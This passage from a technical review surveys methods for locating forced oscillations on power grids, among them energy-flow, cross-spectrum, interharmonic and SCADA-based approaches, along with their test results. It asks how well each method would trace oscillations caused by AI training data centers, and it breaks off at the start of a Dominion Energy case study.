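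The table gives six events that ISO-NE has described. The first four happened before the automatic service began.

| Date | Frequency (Hz) | Result from energy flows | Actual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 15, 2016 | 1.32 | One of three units at a plant | That unit, whose excitation system (the supply for its rotor magnet) had failed |
| June 17, 2016 | 0.22–0.28 | Outside New England, toward New York | About 1,200 miles away |
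| October 3, 2016 | 0.08 | One unit at a large plant | A combined-cycle (gas and steam) unit |
| July 20, 2017 | 1.13 | A few suspect plants | One of them, during a standard test |
| January 11, 2019 | 0.25 | Outside New England, toward New York | The Florida steam turbine |
| Not given | 0.15 | An area with several generators but no PMUs | A solar plant in that area |

The Florida result went out by email while the oscillation was still going on, hours before the Eastern operators confirmed which plant was responsible. It showed only that the source was outside New England, but that was enough for New England's operators to rule out a search of their own plants.

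In the solar case described in *Finishing the Last Mile* (Luo and Kumsi, 2026), the alarm came from a line about 200 miles from the suspect area. The energy flows narrowed the search to that area, and ordinary SCADA readings then identified the plant. The same combination could work for a data center without a PMU if its load cycles slowly enough for SCADA to capture.

*Online Oscillations Analysis at ISO New England* (Maslennikov, 2020) reports that by June 2020 OSL had processed more than 1,200 alerts and alarms and had correctly located every source that ISO-NE knew from other evidence. This strong record on live data is consistent with the method's good results in simulated tests. However, only the cases with independently known sources test its accuracy. There were far fewer than 1,200 of these, and ISO-NE has not said how many.

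The record also contains little evidence about loads. A later presentation, also titled *Online Oscillations Analysis at ISO New England* (Maslennikov, 2022), lists cycling loads among the possible causes of forced oscillations but reports that almost all the sustained oscillations seen in New England came from generators.

ISO-NE follows the same priorities in placing PMUs in New England. Since December 2017, it has required transmission owners to install them at new 345 kV substations. The rule initially also covered places where generators of at least 100 MVA connect (ISO-NE, 2020). By 2026 it covered substations with as little as 20 MVA of planned generation, and more than 100 stations had PMUs. The categories Luo and Kumsi list include generation and voltage-support equipment, but there is no separate category for large loads. A new data center could therefore connect at a lower-voltage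 substation that has no PMU.

ISO-NE licenses a Matlab version of the method, OSLp, to organizations that apply in writing. By 2023, more than 26 organizations had requested the software and India's grid operator was running it in its control center, according to ISO Newswire's *ISO-NE continues to gain international recognition for innovative Oscillation Source Location Technology*. ISO-NE has since converted the whole process into modules for openPDC, a public program that collects and aligns PMU data.

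In New England, the results long reached operators by email because the PMU system ran outside the protected network that control rooms use for operating decisions. A team of about 50 people has rebuilt the system to meet NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which set strict security rules for that network. The team installed the new version in a test environment in December 2025 and scheduled the move to live operation for December 2026.

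### Finding the source region from tie lines

The first stage of ISO-NE's search needs PMUs only on the lines between regions. The energy flows on those lines show which region contains the source, even if nobody shares data from inside that region. After the Florida event, NERC recommended that reliability coordinators consider building such a system for the whole interconnection.

The Eastern Interconnection Situational Awareness and Monitoring System (ESAMS) is an attempt to do so. PNNL and the software company Electric Power Group developed it, and PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region and parts of the Midwest, hosted a first trial from June 2021 to March 2022. A cloud version went live on October 1, 2025. *Field Demonstration of Cloud-Based Oscillation Monitoring in the Eastern Interconnection* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports that this version uses PMU data from 73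 lines and other transmission elements in ISO-NE and PJM, and costs about $1,200 a month to run. These measurements let it distinguish five regions: New Brunswick, New England, New York with Ontario, PJM, and the rest of the interconnection.

ESAMS detects oscillations with a multi-channel periodogram and calculates energy flow directly from the spectrum, without a band-pass filter. *Cloud-Based Oscillation Monitoring* (Follum, 2026) reports that ESAMS identifies the source region as the one with the largest net export of oscillation energy. It uses the net because, although the source region would ideally send energy out on all its ties, measurement errors can reverse the apparent flow on one or two. ESAMS's daily reports include oscillations of at least 2 MW. In the first trial, participants also received immediate notices of those above 10 MW.

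Luo and Chen list 23 events from the cloud version. Most were between 0.1 and 1 Hz, with peak-to-peak swings of 2 to 25 MW. No event below 1 Hz lasted longer than 26 minutes. The only two that continued for more than an hour were intermittent oscillations at 1.51 and 2.63 Hz. A training job that ran for days at a steady 0.25 Hz would appear as a much longer event, unless the detector repeatedly lost it and reported it as many short ones. The list shows no sign of such a job large enough to swing the power on the monitored lines by 2 MW, but it doesn't cover weaker signals.

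ESAMS supplements the tools that coordinators use within their own regions. If it traced an oscillation only to PJM, that would leave a very large area to search, including northern Virginia and its many data centers.

### When resistance looks like a source

The conservation argument above omits the resistance of real lines and many real loads. In their 2018 paper, Chevalier and colleagues worked out how each basic component affects oscillation energy. A constant-power load contributes nothing, and a simple generator with positive damping never supplies any. A resistive load can appear as a source or a sink, depending on the phase difference between two parts of the voltage swing, so the same load could switch roles from one oscillation to the next.

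The effect shows up in New England's data. During 17 oscillations over about a month in 2018, at frequencies from 0.195 to 0.576 Hz, a group of loads near Boston appeared to supply energy every time, but at most about a tenth as much as the true source. Maslennikov later examined the Boston loads over 1,242 events and concluded that the effect did not seriously disturb the overall pattern.

One of ISO-NE's safeguards doesn't work for data centers. Maslennikov, Luo and colleagues advised engineers to compare only the energy flows of generators, so that they wouldn't mistake resistance in loads and lines for the source. An engineer looking for a training cluster has to include loads, and must then distinguish a cluster that drives an oscillation from a city district that only appears to. A positive rate is good evidence that a site is the source if it is large, but not if it is only a few percent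 of the total.

Chevalier, Vorobev and Turitsyn (2019) prove in *A Passivity Interpretation of Energy-Based Forced Oscillation Source Location Methods* that no formula in a large class can remove the problem. They consider every quadratic energy function, meaning one that multiplies voltage deviations by current deviations with fixed weights. They look for one that makes every ordinary component passive, so that it can absorb or store oscillation energy but never supply it. Their grid is the standard "classical" model with simple generators, constant-power loads and lossy lines, meaning lines with resistance.

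The proof works by elimination. Inductors and capacitors respond to a voltage swing in exactly opposite ways, so a formula that showed an inductor absorbing energy would show a capacitor supplying it. A suitable formula must therefore give zero for both. It must also give zero for a generator with almost no damping, because the generator's response reverses as the forcing frequency passes its resonance. Only one family of formulas meets these requirements, and it includes DEF's. Under every formula in the family, a resistor can either supply or absorb energy, so no quadratic energy function makes all the components passive. Without resistance, DEF would be fully reliable in this model.

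The same paper gives a way to predict whether DEF will work for a possible source bus at a given frequency. Using a model of the grid, an engineer calculates two eigenvalues that describe how the rest of the grid would respond to a source there. If both are positive, the grid absorbs energy however the source swings, and DEF will work. If one is negative, the grid can also return energy, and the result is unreliable.

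Chevalier and his coauthors tested this on the 39-bus New England model, with a 2 Hz oscillation from a generator at bus 31. Without line resistance, the eigenvalues were 0.007 and 2.11, and the arrows pointed clearly to the source. They then raised the average ratio of resistance to reactance on the lines from 6% to 15% and let the loads vary with voltage and frequency. The eigenvalues became −2.52 and 4.77. Every generator, including the source, now appeared to absorb energy, and the lines appeared to produce it.

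In a 179-bus Western model, the dissipating energy flow (DEF) method failed after constant-impedance loads replaced the constant-power ones and damping was added at the source generator. These changes were chosen to make DEF fail, so the results show how it can break down but give little indication of how often it does. Faster voltage regulators on the generators also made one eigenvalue slightly negative in a grid with no resistance.

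A grid operator could run this calculation before any oscillation occurs, for the bus of each large data center and at a range of likely iteration frequencies. The accuracy of the result would depend on the model, and the load models are often its least certain part.

### Sources behind power electronics

In principle, DEF suits data centers fed through electronic converters. If the converters keep consumption independent of the grid's voltage, the site acts as a constant-power load, which adds no oscillation energy of its own. Any oscillation energy it supplies then comes from fluctuations in the computing work. At 0.25 Hz, these affect the grid much as a turbine's fluctuating mechanical power would.

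Among other sources connected through converters, DEF narrowed the search correctly for New England's solar plant but failed in a similar case in Denmark. Chen, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Post-Event Analysis with Real-World Oscillation Data from Denmark*, ran ISO-NE's OSLp on data from 19 PMU locations during an oscillation at about 0.16 Hz. It indicated locations 14 and 15, but the Danish grid operator, Energinet, had traced the oscillation to a converter-connected plant with incorrect control settings at location 19.

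DEF is similarly inconsistent in simulations. *A Data-Driven Forced Oscillation Locating Method for Power Systems with Inverter-Based Resources* (2025) simulates oscillations driven by solar and wind plants at 0.379, 0.614 and 1.27 Hz. DEF identifies the right bus in one of the cases described in detail, but in another it identifies bus 4031 when the source is at bus 5032.

The kind of oscillation may be part of the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Identifiability Limits of Forced Oscillation Sources in Power Systems*, simulated a four-generator grid in which one generator's voltage setting oscillated at 0.4 Hz. DEF identified that generator in only two of four time windows, although the raw measurements contained enough information to identify it every time. The largest term in DEF is usually real power, so the method is poorly suited to sources that act mainly through voltage and reactive power.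 An AI training load varies mostly in real power, so it should be easier for DEF to trace than a badly tuned voltage control.

The software can still misidentify real-power sources if its decision rule is too simple. In another of Sun's tests, it always chose the generator with the highest DE value. When generator 4 was the source, all four values were negative, and the software chose generator 2 because its value was the least negative. In such cases, it would be safer to report that no monitored site looks like a source. If the PMUs cover only power plants, the software could wrongly choose the least negative plant when the source is an unmonitored load, such as a data center.

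Correctly locating the source site doesn't identify the cause inside it. Sun proves that two causes are indistinguishable if their steady effects on the available measurements differ only in overall size and timing. For example, an oscillating signal that enters a control system before a filter can produce the same pattern outside as one that enters after it, because at a single frequency the filter changes only the signal's size and phase. By the same reasoning, a 0.25 Hz swing from GPUs and one from a faulty power supply could look identical at the point of interconnection. The start of the oscillation, its harmonics or a measurement inside the facility might distinguish them.

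### Variants of the method

Complex DEF (CDEF) keeps more of the information in the original integral. Ordinary DEF uses only the imaginary part of ∫*I*\* d*V*. As Sun writes it, CDEF scores each line by

(Im *W* + *K*·Re *W*)/√(1 + *K*²),

where *W* is now the whole complex integral and *K* is a constant chosen for the grid. Setting *K* to zero gives ordinary DEF. For a Western test system, Sun follows earlier work and uses 0.135, which is equivalent to rotating the measurement by about 8°. Such a rotation can recover a distinction that the imaginary part alone loses. But CDEF is still a quadratic energy function, so the proof by Chevalier and his coauthors rules out a value of *K* that works for every component.

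For sources that act through voltage, engineers can check directly whether reactive power and voltage rise and fall together. This test identified the right generator in all four of Sun's windows. In the Danish case, the test left three candidates, locations 7, 11 and 19. Energinet settled on location 19 partly because it knew which new plants were being tested. The check would help with a badly set converter, but it has no obvious advantage for a load whose real power is cycling.

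Dominion traced a 14.7 Hz oscillation to the input stage of a data center's backup power supplies, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*. PMUs measure poorly at such frequencies, so tracing these faster oscillations requires different data. Maslennikov's 2022 presentation proposes calculating the energy from voltage and current samples taken at least 200 times a second, and including both sidebands. *Identification of Sub/Super-Synchronous Control Interaction Paths Using Dissipative Energy Flow* (2025) applies the energy method to sub- and super-synchronous interactions between control systems.

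A changing frequency is a more likely problem with training loads. Even with 10% random variation in iteration length, most of a 0.25 Hz cycle's spectral line fits inside ISO-NE's 0.05 Hz filter band. But if the iteration lengthens from four seconds to five, the cycle drops to 0.20 Hz and leaves the band. Follum's frequency-domain method is even more sensitive to frequency changes because it calculates the flow at a single point in the spectrum. In Follum's simulations, frequency errors of up to 1/60 Hz degraded it much more than they did the band-pass version.

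Gill Estevez and colleagues developed a variant of the DEF method that tracks a changing frequency. They simulated a generator whose square-wave forcing sped up from 0.1 to 0.3 Hz over 100 seconds. A fixed filter at 0.2 Hz picked up a clear energy flow only between the 40th and 60th seconds, while the oscillation was passing through its band. The new method traced the changing frequency of the fundamental and each harmonic, extracted each as a separate signal, and applied the DEF formula. It identified the source throughout, and the third harmonic confirmed the result from the fundamental. Splitting the record into ten-second pieces and giving each its own filter worked almost as well.

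## Other ways to locate a source, and how the methods score in tests

DEF needs voltage and current phasors from lines near the source, and many data centers have no PMU nearby. Other methods can use voltage measurements alone, slow SCADA readings or raw waveforms. Almost all published tests of them use power plants as the sources, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how well the methods would find an AI load.

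### Amplitude and mode shape

The simplest method ranks sites by the size of their power swings. *Datasets for Power System Forced Oscillation Responses (DPSYFOR)* (Joshi and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a version in which the suspected source is the generator with the largest swing in either real or reactive power. A large swing in real power suggests a fault in the governor, which controls the turbine's mechanical power, while a large swing in reactive power suggests one in the exciter, which controls voltage. The method requires power readings from every candidate and is unreliable near resonance.

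Mode-shape methods compare the voltage or frequency swings at different places, so they don't need current measurements. Looking for the largest swing has the same weakness as ranking power swings. Zhu (2022) describes a tool from the Electric Power Research Institute that instead looks for the place that swings first, using only voltage phasors and the PMUs' map coordinates. If the phase is 280° at one PMU and 245° at another, the first leads by 35°, which is about 0.4 seconds at 0.25 Hz. The source is usually in the area with the greatest lead, and the lead is smaller in neighboring areas.

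*A Survey of Oscillation Localization Techniques in Power Systems* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers validated a phase method of this kind on the 2019 Florida oscillation. But phase can mislead too, because a generator that contributes little damping also tends to lead, whether or not it is the source. Near resonance, the mode itself largely determines which regions swing together and which swing in opposition. A lead of 200° is also indistinguishable from a lag of 160°. The method is therefore better at suggesting a region than at identifying one facility.

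Two older approaches in the survey are even less suited to training clusters. Damping-torque methods split the torque on each generator's rotor into a part that follows the rotor's angle and a part that follows its speed. A generator is a possible source if its speed-related part is negative. A data center has no such rotor, so these methods can't identify one as the source.

Traveling-wave methods use the moment when an oscillation first reaches each PMU. If the wave spreads at speed *v* from a source at (*x*₀, *y*₀), starting at time *t*₀, then its arrival time *t*ᵢ at a PMU at (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) satisfies

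(*x*ᵢ − *x*₀)² + (*y*ᵢ − *y*₀)² = *v*²(*t*ᵢ − *t*₀)².

Investigators can locate the source of an oscillation from its arrival times at several sensors. However, the speed at which it travels varies across a real grid, and the method needs an oscillation with a clear start. An investigator who noticed an oscillation from an AI training job days after it began would have to wait for the job to pause and restart.

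### Cross-spectra

The cross-power spectral density (CPSD) method of Osipov, Konstantinopoulos and Chow (2021), in *Cross Power Spectral Density based Approach for Locating Oscillations in Power Systems*, is closely related to DEF. A cross-spectrum compares two signals at one frequency. Its size is the product of their amplitudes, and its angle is the phase difference between them. For a site's voltage angle *θ* and the power *P* it sends to the grid, the imaginary part is proportional to

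*A*_P·*A*_θ·sin(φ_P − φ_θ).

Grid frequency is the rate of change of the voltage angle, so in an oscillation at frequency *f*, it swings 2π*f* times as much as the angle and leads it by a quarter of a cycle. Substituting this into DEF's real-power term gives the expression above multiplied by π*f*. At a given oscillation frequency, the two methods therefore rank sites identically by this term alone.

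*A Data-Driven Forced Oscillation Locating Method for Power Systems with Inverter-Based Resources* tests a version of CPSD that computes three cross-spectra for each site: voltage angle with real power, voltage magnitude with reactive power, and voltage magnitude with real power. The site with the largest positive imaginary part is the suspected source. CPSD keeps the real-power and reactive-power terms separate instead of adding them as DEF does, so a negative value in one cannot cancel a positive value in the other.

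CPSD needs the same voltage and current phasors as DEF. To prepare the voltage angles, Osipov and colleagues convert them to radians, remove the artificial jumps where an angle passes 180°, and subtract a reference to eliminate slow drift. Dominion has also used cross-spectra in its work on data centers.

The typical failure is a wrong estimate of the oscillation's frequency. In the same data-driven paper, the researchers simulated a solar plant whose forcing switched every five seconds among 0.379, 0.614 and 1.27 Hz. The highest peaks in the spectrum of the 40-second record were at 0.525, 0.675 and 0.725 Hz, none of which was a true forcing frequency. CPSD failed to identify the plant at any of those peaks, but it did identify the plant when the researchers supplied the correct frequency of 1.27 Hz. A training job whose pace changes would cause the same difficulty unless the analyst first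 tracked the oscillation's frequency.

### Interharmonic power

A power swing produces sidebands around 60 Hz, called interharmonics, which carry small amounts of power. Xu and Xu (2026), in *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data*, use the direction of this power to find the source. The method identifies a generator as a source when its interharmonic power has the same sign as its 60 Hz power, and a load as a source when the signs are opposite.

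The rule for loads follows from the direction of power flow at each frequency. A data center draws 60 Hz power from the grid. If its own fluctuations create the sidebands, it also pushes sideband current through the grid's lines and equipment, whose resistance absorbs power at those frequencies. The data center supplies that power, so sideband power flows out of it while 60 Hz power flows in. If the oscillation comes from elsewhere and the data center only absorbs some of it, both sideband and 60 Hz power flow in.

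A 100 MW data center fluctuating at 10 Hz would send only about 2 kW into the grid at each sideband frequency. This assumes that each sideband in its current is 10% as large as the 60 Hz current, and that the grid behaves like a simple impedance with a short-circuit strength of 5,000 MVA and a resistance one-tenth of its reactance. The sideband voltage and current would then be within about six degrees of being a quarter-cycle apart, so a larger error in their measured phase difference could reverse the sign of the calculated power.

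The method works best with waveform data, but Xu and Xu show how to apply it to phasors:

1. Estimate the oscillation frequency *f* from the spectrum of the phasor magnitude.
2. Assume that the waveform contains the 60 Hz wave and sidebands at 60 − *f* and 60 + *f*.
3. Find the sizes and phases of these three waves that best reproduce the reported phasors over one period of the oscillation. There are six unknowns, and each phasor supplies two numbers, so three phasors are enough in theory. Xu and Xu recommend at least six.
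4. Do this for both voltage and current, calculate the power in each sideband, and compare its sign with that of the 60 Hz power.

Results from phasors closely matched those from waveforms for a wind farm oscillating at 3.5 Hz. For a solar farm oscillating at 15 Hz, the match was less close, but the phasors still gave the right answer. When the oscillation is above about 20 Hz, the upper sideband lies beyond 80 Hz, and Xu and Xu conclude that phasor data are no longer adequate. Interharmonics at 15, 45 and 75 Hz also all appear as a 15 Hz oscillation in the phasors, so the analyst has to choose among them from knowledge of the equipment.

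The method has not been shown to work for the main training cycle. Xu and Xu argue that a frequency error of 0.5 Hz, the resolution of a two-second record, hardly matters because it is less than 1% of 60 Hz. But a four-second training iteration produces an oscillation at 0.25 Hz, and the error is twice that. The calculation is also very sensitive to the PMU's time stamps and to any difference between the grid's actual frequency and 60 Hz. A deviation of 0.02 Hz is only 0.2% of a 10 Hz sideband spacing but 8% of a 0.25 Hz spacing. Interharmonic power therefore looks more useful for tracing a data center's fluctuations of several hertz than for tracing its iteration cycle.

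### Learned responses and trained networks

Another approach compares the measured oscillation with the pattern that each possible source would produce. The transfer function *H* gives this pattern for a source at location *ℓ*. If *x*ₖ is the oscillation measured at PMU *k*, the software finds the input *u* that minimizes

Σₖ |*H*ₗₖ(*f*)·*u* − *x*ₖ|²

for each candidate location, and chooses the location with the smallest remaining error.

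An accurate grid model would supply *H*, but operators rarely have one. In *Data-driven Forced Oscillation Localization using Inferred Impulse Responses*, Liu, Zhu and Kekatos (2023) instead learn the responses from the small random fluctuations of normal operation. They recommend at least ten minutes of normal data and 20 seconds of the oscillation. The method can use voltage angles, frequencies or line flows, but it needs a PMU close to each candidate source.

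Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 68-bus grid. With PMUs near the generators but not at them, it pinpointed 88% of governor sources and 36% of exciter sources. The source was either the chosen location or one of its neighbors in 98% of governor cases and 94% of exciter cases. When two generators forced oscillations at different frequencies, as several computing clusters in one region might, it pinpointed both in only 44% of cases, although both were usually in the neighborhoods it reported.

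The method's theory treats the forcing as an input to a generator. Liu and colleagues say the theory could be extended to loads but give this low priority, because the controls in load electronics usually act too fast to excite inter-area modes. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI training, where the computing work itself sets a cycle of several seconds.

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) fits equations of motion directly to the measurements. It includes sine and cosine terms at the oscillation's frequency for every generator and converter, then removes terms that contribute little. If a large sine or cosine term remains, its generator or converter is identified as the source. The data-driven paper applies this method to 40 seconds of data. Its approach requires measurements at every candidate source, including some from inside converters, although a PMU at the connection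 point can replace those when a bus has only one generator.

Extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD) also fits a model to the data, then calculates how strongly each site participates in the oscillation. Chen and colleagues report that it correctly identified the faulty solar park in Denmark that DEF had missed. In this blind test, the researchers had no information about the grid beyond the phasors. The result is encouraging, but reactive power at that 145 MW park also swung much more than at the other sites, so ranking sites by amplitude would probably have found it too.

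Neural networks learn the patterns from simulated oscillations instead of from the grid's own fluctuations. They can identify a source that has no PMU if the simulations included sources at that location. They need many examples and usually have to be retrained when the grid changes. A network trained only on faulty generators could not identify a data center as the source.

### Searching SCADA data in the West

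Peak Reliability, the West's reliability coordinator at the time, had plenty of PMU data, but little of it came from power plants. Most Western PMUs monitored the main transmission routes. *Source Location of Forced Oscillations Using Synchrophasor and SCADA Data*, by O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, reports that PMUs covered only tens of generators, while SCADA covered more than 2,000. Mode shapes from the PMUs typically pointed to an area with dozens of candidate plants.

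On January 27, 2015, PMUs recorded a 1.12 Hz oscillation for about 40 minutes. The strongest signals came from an area with more than 50 generating substations. Engineers needed several weeks to find the source by searching SCADA records by hand, so the team developed two ways to automate the search.

SCADA readings can help locate the source of a 1.12 Hz oscillation, even though they arrive every one to ten seconds, far too slowly to trace the waveform. The PMUs have already measured the frequency, so the search only has to find which generator's output became unusually variable while the oscillation was present. Slow readings can show this because they catch the oscillation at different points in its cycle. Readings taken at scattered points of a sine wave with amplitude *A* have a standard deviation of *A*/√2, however far apart they are.

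The software first resamples all the SCADA data to one reading every ten seconds. The Pattern Mining Algorithm (PMA) then removes slow trends and counts the readings that deviate by more than three times the normal standard deviation. A generator's score is the share of such readings during the oscillation minus their share at other times. For the generator that caused the January oscillation, 56 of 241 readings exceeded the limit during the event, compared with 5 of 840 at other times, so it scored 0.23. The next two generators scored 0.13 and 0.12.

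The Maximal Variance Ratio Algorithm (MVRA) divides a signal's standard deviation during the oscillation by its standard deviation beforehand, then multiplies the ratio by the number of times the signal crosses its average. The multiplication favors repeated swings over a single ramp. In one oscillation, the standard deviation of the source generator's power rose from 0.56 to 4.87 MW. Both algorithms ranked that generator first in under two seconds, and its owner confirmed a mechanical failure. The generators ranked second and third were at the same plant and were responding to the faulty one.

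The algorithms found the same generator when the oscillation returned the next day. In March 2015, they found another generator after only five minutes (about 30 readings) of oscillation at 1.47 Hz. The generator's owner confirmed a control problem.

Peak then built a tool that checked PMU data every minute for sustained oscillations and searched SCADA when it found one. *Real-time Forced Oscillation Detection and Source Location in the Western Interconnection* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a case near 0.4 Hz in which MVRA pointed to a hydroelectric generator. The owner confirmed that it had been running at an output where water flow through the turbine is rough. *Recent Progress on Forced Oscillation Detection and Source Locating Findings* (Ning and Zhang, 2018) reports three more hydroelectric cases, including one at 1.23 Hz that the plant's own data system could not detect.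 Ning and Zhang also acknowledge that the SCADA search cannot always find the source.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a similar search could cover loads. To include data centers, an operator would need SCADA readings from each large site. Without them, the software would rank only generators and might choose one that was merely responding to the oscillation. The software would also need a period without the oscillation for comparison, which might be hard to find if a training job had been running for weeks.

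Some iteration lengths may be hard to detect. A steady five-second cycle would look flat in perfectly regular ten-second readings. A steady four-second cycle would appear at 0.05 Hz, outside the 0.005–0.035 Hz band that MVRA originally kept. The 1.12 and 1.47 Hz oscillations appeared inside the band, at 0.02 and 0.03 Hz. Irregular SCADA timing and uneven iterations should reduce this problem in practice. MVRA found the generator near 0.4 Hz, even though an oscillation at exactly that frequency completes four cycles in ten seconds and would look flat in regular readings.

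### The 2021 contest

A task force of the engineering association IEEE held a contest with NASPI in 2021 to compare methods on the same data. Sixty teams from 11 countries signed up, and 21 of them submitted answers (Wang and Maslennikov, 2021, *IEEE-NASPI Oscillation Source Location Contest*).

The organizers simulated oscillations on a 240-bus model of the Western grid with 146 generators at 56 power plants. Teams typically received voltage phasors from 58 buses and power-flow data from only 23 of the plants and from lines between areas. *GE's Solution* (Zheng, 2021) describes other difficulties: the data mixed both classes of PMU and included bad samples, some short circuits or line failures obscured the start of an oscillation, and some forcing frequencies changed over time or matched a natural mode.

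For each of 13 cases, teams had to name the source's area, bus, type of equipment and faulty controller. The correct area earned three points. The exact bus earned another three, and a neighboring bus earned one. The equipment and controller were worth one point each, with a point deducted for a wrong answer. A team that named the wrong area scored zero for the whole case.

Teams from General Electric (GE) and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute tied for first with 110 points, which the organizers considered close to perfect. The University of Buenos Aires came third with 99. The median score was 55, and the lowest was 17. Follum, Maslennikov and Farantatos (2021) conclude in *IEEE/NASPI Oscillation Source Location Contest* that energy-based methods performed best and that machine-learning and model-based methods did less well overall. They add that implementation details could be critical.

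All three top teams used energy flow in some form. The Rensselaer team used CPSD. The Buenos Aires team first estimated the network's state from the incomplete data, then applied DEF (Gill Estevez, Marchi and Galarza, 2021, *2021 IEEE-NASPI Oscillation Source Location Contest*). GE fed DEF values from the monitored lines into a neural network trained on more than 20,000 simulated oscillations. GE then simulated suspect power plants to find those whose simulated behavior did not match the measurements.

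One of GE's cases shows how an investigator could wrongly blame a load. The source was a generator at bus 7031 whose power flow no PMU measured. GE's neural network gave that bus a 95% probability of being the source. The team also estimated the demand at another bus by adding up its line flows, calculating the unmeasured ones from differences in voltage angle. By this estimate, the load appeared to swing by 200 to 300 MW. A discrepancy of only about 0.1° in the voltage angle cast doubt on the estimate, and Zheng suggests that mixing PMU classes contributed to the discrepancy. Anyone estimating a data center's swing from incomplete PMU data could make the same mistake.

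PMU class had little effect on most teams' answers. In an unscored 14th case, 13 teams analyzed the same oscillations recorded by different mixtures of P-class and M-class devices, and 11 teams reached the same answers for every mixture.

In nine of the 13 scored cases, the largest power swing was not at a source. The organizers had searched more than 1,000 simulations for cases that would defeat amplitude ranking or DEF, so this does not mean that amplitude ranking fails 70% of the time in practice. Maslennikov, who helped design the contest, also developed ISO-NE's DEF software, which the organizers used to check the cases. But the contest does not seem to have favored DEF, since the organizers deliberately looked for cases where it fails.

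### Washington State's 27,000 cases

Thirteen hand-picked cases are too few to estimate how often a method succeeds. Joshi and Venkatasubramanian have since simulated 27,000 oscillations on the 240-bus model and on a 15,000-bus model of the Western grid that reproduces the 1996 blackout. They forced generators at frequencies from 0.1 to 1.5 Hz in 0.1 Hz steps, at strengths of 1%, 5% and 10%. Each record lasts four minutes, and the forcing starts halfway through.

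The table gives the share of sources that each of two methods identified on the 240-bus model. The ranges cover different forcing strengths and groups of cases.

| Source | DEF | Amplitude ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 98–100% | 33–75% |
| Exciter | 39–62% | 2–41% |

Amplitude ranking improved with stronger forcing. In one group of governor cases, its accuracy rose from 38% at a forcing strength of 1% to 67% at 10%, while DEF stayed near 99%. DEF was much less accurate for exciters.

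These sources are all generator controls. A training cluster varies mainly in real power, so the governor results are the closer comparison. They probably still overstate DEF's accuracy in a search for a data center. The data set includes the power output at every generator bus, but real operators measure only some of those buses. The software also had only generators to choose from. In a real search, it would have to rule out loads that appear to supply energy but don't.

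### Tests in which the source is not a generator

In one of the contest's cases, Case 11, the source was a load. The organizers' summary gives only each team's total score, so it doesn't show how many teams found that load. The winning scores suggest that the best methods can handle such a case, but a single case is weak evidence of reliability.

More tests of this kind should be easy to produce, because Wang and Maslennikov describe a ready-made simulation component that makes a load oscillate, and a script can apply it at many locations and frequencies. Running each method on a data set like Washington State's, but with data centers as the sources, could show directly how often it finds them.

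Xu and Xu cite field measurements from an earlier study of interharmonic power that included loads with variable-frequency drives, which control motor speed electronically. The method located the sources correctly, but it used waveforms instead of phasors, and motor drives are a different kind of load from training clusters.

Solar and wind plants may be the best available substitutes for data centers in inter-area tests, because they also connect through power electronics and can vary in real power. The data-driven paper reports 27 tests in which such plants forced oscillations at frequencies matching modes of the 240-bus model. DEF and CPSD each identified the correct bus in 25 tests, and SINDy in all 27. These results suggest that DEF's earlier failures with converter-connected sources are less typical when the forcing is in real power.

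The results changed when the source was inside the controls of a high-voltage direct-current link. CPSD then identified the correct end of the link in eight of nine tests, SINDy in five and DEF in four. SINDy always traced the oscillation to the link, but sometimes to the wrong end. The paper's authors developed the SINDy method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

*Synthetic Point-on-Wave Dataset for Benchmarking Subsynchronous Oscillation Source Localization Techniques* (Gill Estevez, Maslennikov and Wang, 2026) provides simulated waveforms of faster oscillations, from 1.47 to 22.15 Hz, sampled 500 times a second. All the sources are inverters rather than loads.

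### Which method suits which data

The frequencies in this table come mainly from published tests, so a method may also work outside them.

| Method | Data needed | Frequencies | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude ranking | Power swings at every candidate site | Any that the instrument records accurately | A distant site swings more than the source near resonance |
| Mode-shape phase | Voltage phasors across the grid | Inter-area range, about 0.1–1 Hz | The mode's own shape hides the source near resonance |
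| DEF | Voltage and current phasors near the source or along the path to it | About 0.1–1.5 Hz | Exciter sources, line and load resistance |
| CPSD | Voltage and current phasors at candidate sites | About 0.4–1.3 Hz | A wrong or changing frequency estimate |
| Interharmonic power from phasors | Voltage and current phasors at each site, with accurate time stamps | Several hertz to about 20 Hz | Phase errors, or sidebands at unexpected frequencies |
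| Interharmonic power from waveforms | Voltage and current waveforms at each site | Also above 20 Hz | Few sites have suitable recordings |
| Learned responses | At least ten minutes of normal PMU data, and a PMU near each candidate | About 0.1–0.8 Hz | Chooses a neighbor of the source |
| Neural network using DEF values | Some line flows and many simulated examples | About 0.6–1.3 Hz | Sources or grid conditions missing from the training data |
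| PMU detection with a SCADA search | PMU data for timing, and SCADA from every candidate | About 0.4–1.5 Hz | The source is missing from the SCADA list, or there is no quiet period for comparison |

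## Oscillations already traced to data centers

Grid companies have traced several oscillations to data centers since 2022, usually with instruments already installed at or near the load. Most came from power electronics that were not working properly. The case most similar to AI training is a 0.4 Hz power swing that Dominion Energy investigated in July 2025. It came from a data center's ordinary operation, and its frequency was within the range of the inter-area modes.

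### A line outage and a 0.4 Hz swing

*Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, by Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, describes a small 230 kV network with four substations (C, S, H and P) and no power plants. Substation H supplied a 100 MW data center. Electricity reached the network by two paths, one through P and the other along a line between C and a 500 kV substation, D.

When a line at P went out of service, the C–D line became the area's only supply. Its power flow began swinging by 10 to 15 MW, and alarms indicated that the line had reached 90% of its thermal limit. The alarms came and went because SCADA sampled the 2.5-second cycle sometimes near its peak and sometimes near its trough.

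The swings looked like instability because they followed an outage that had weakened the local grid, and Dominion had already seen a data center's equipment become unstable under similar conditions. The company's digital fault recorders at C, D, S and H were already measuring the data center's power directly. They sampled the waveforms 4,800 times a second and calculated phasors from them, which the engineers studied at 30 readings a second.

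The engineers first compared the power spectrum of the C–D line before and after the outage. New peaks had appeared at 0.40 Hz and its harmonics. The harmonics were an early hint of an outside input. The oscillation was mostly in real power, whereas many of Dominion's earlier oscillations had involved reactive power and voltage.

### From the line to one feed

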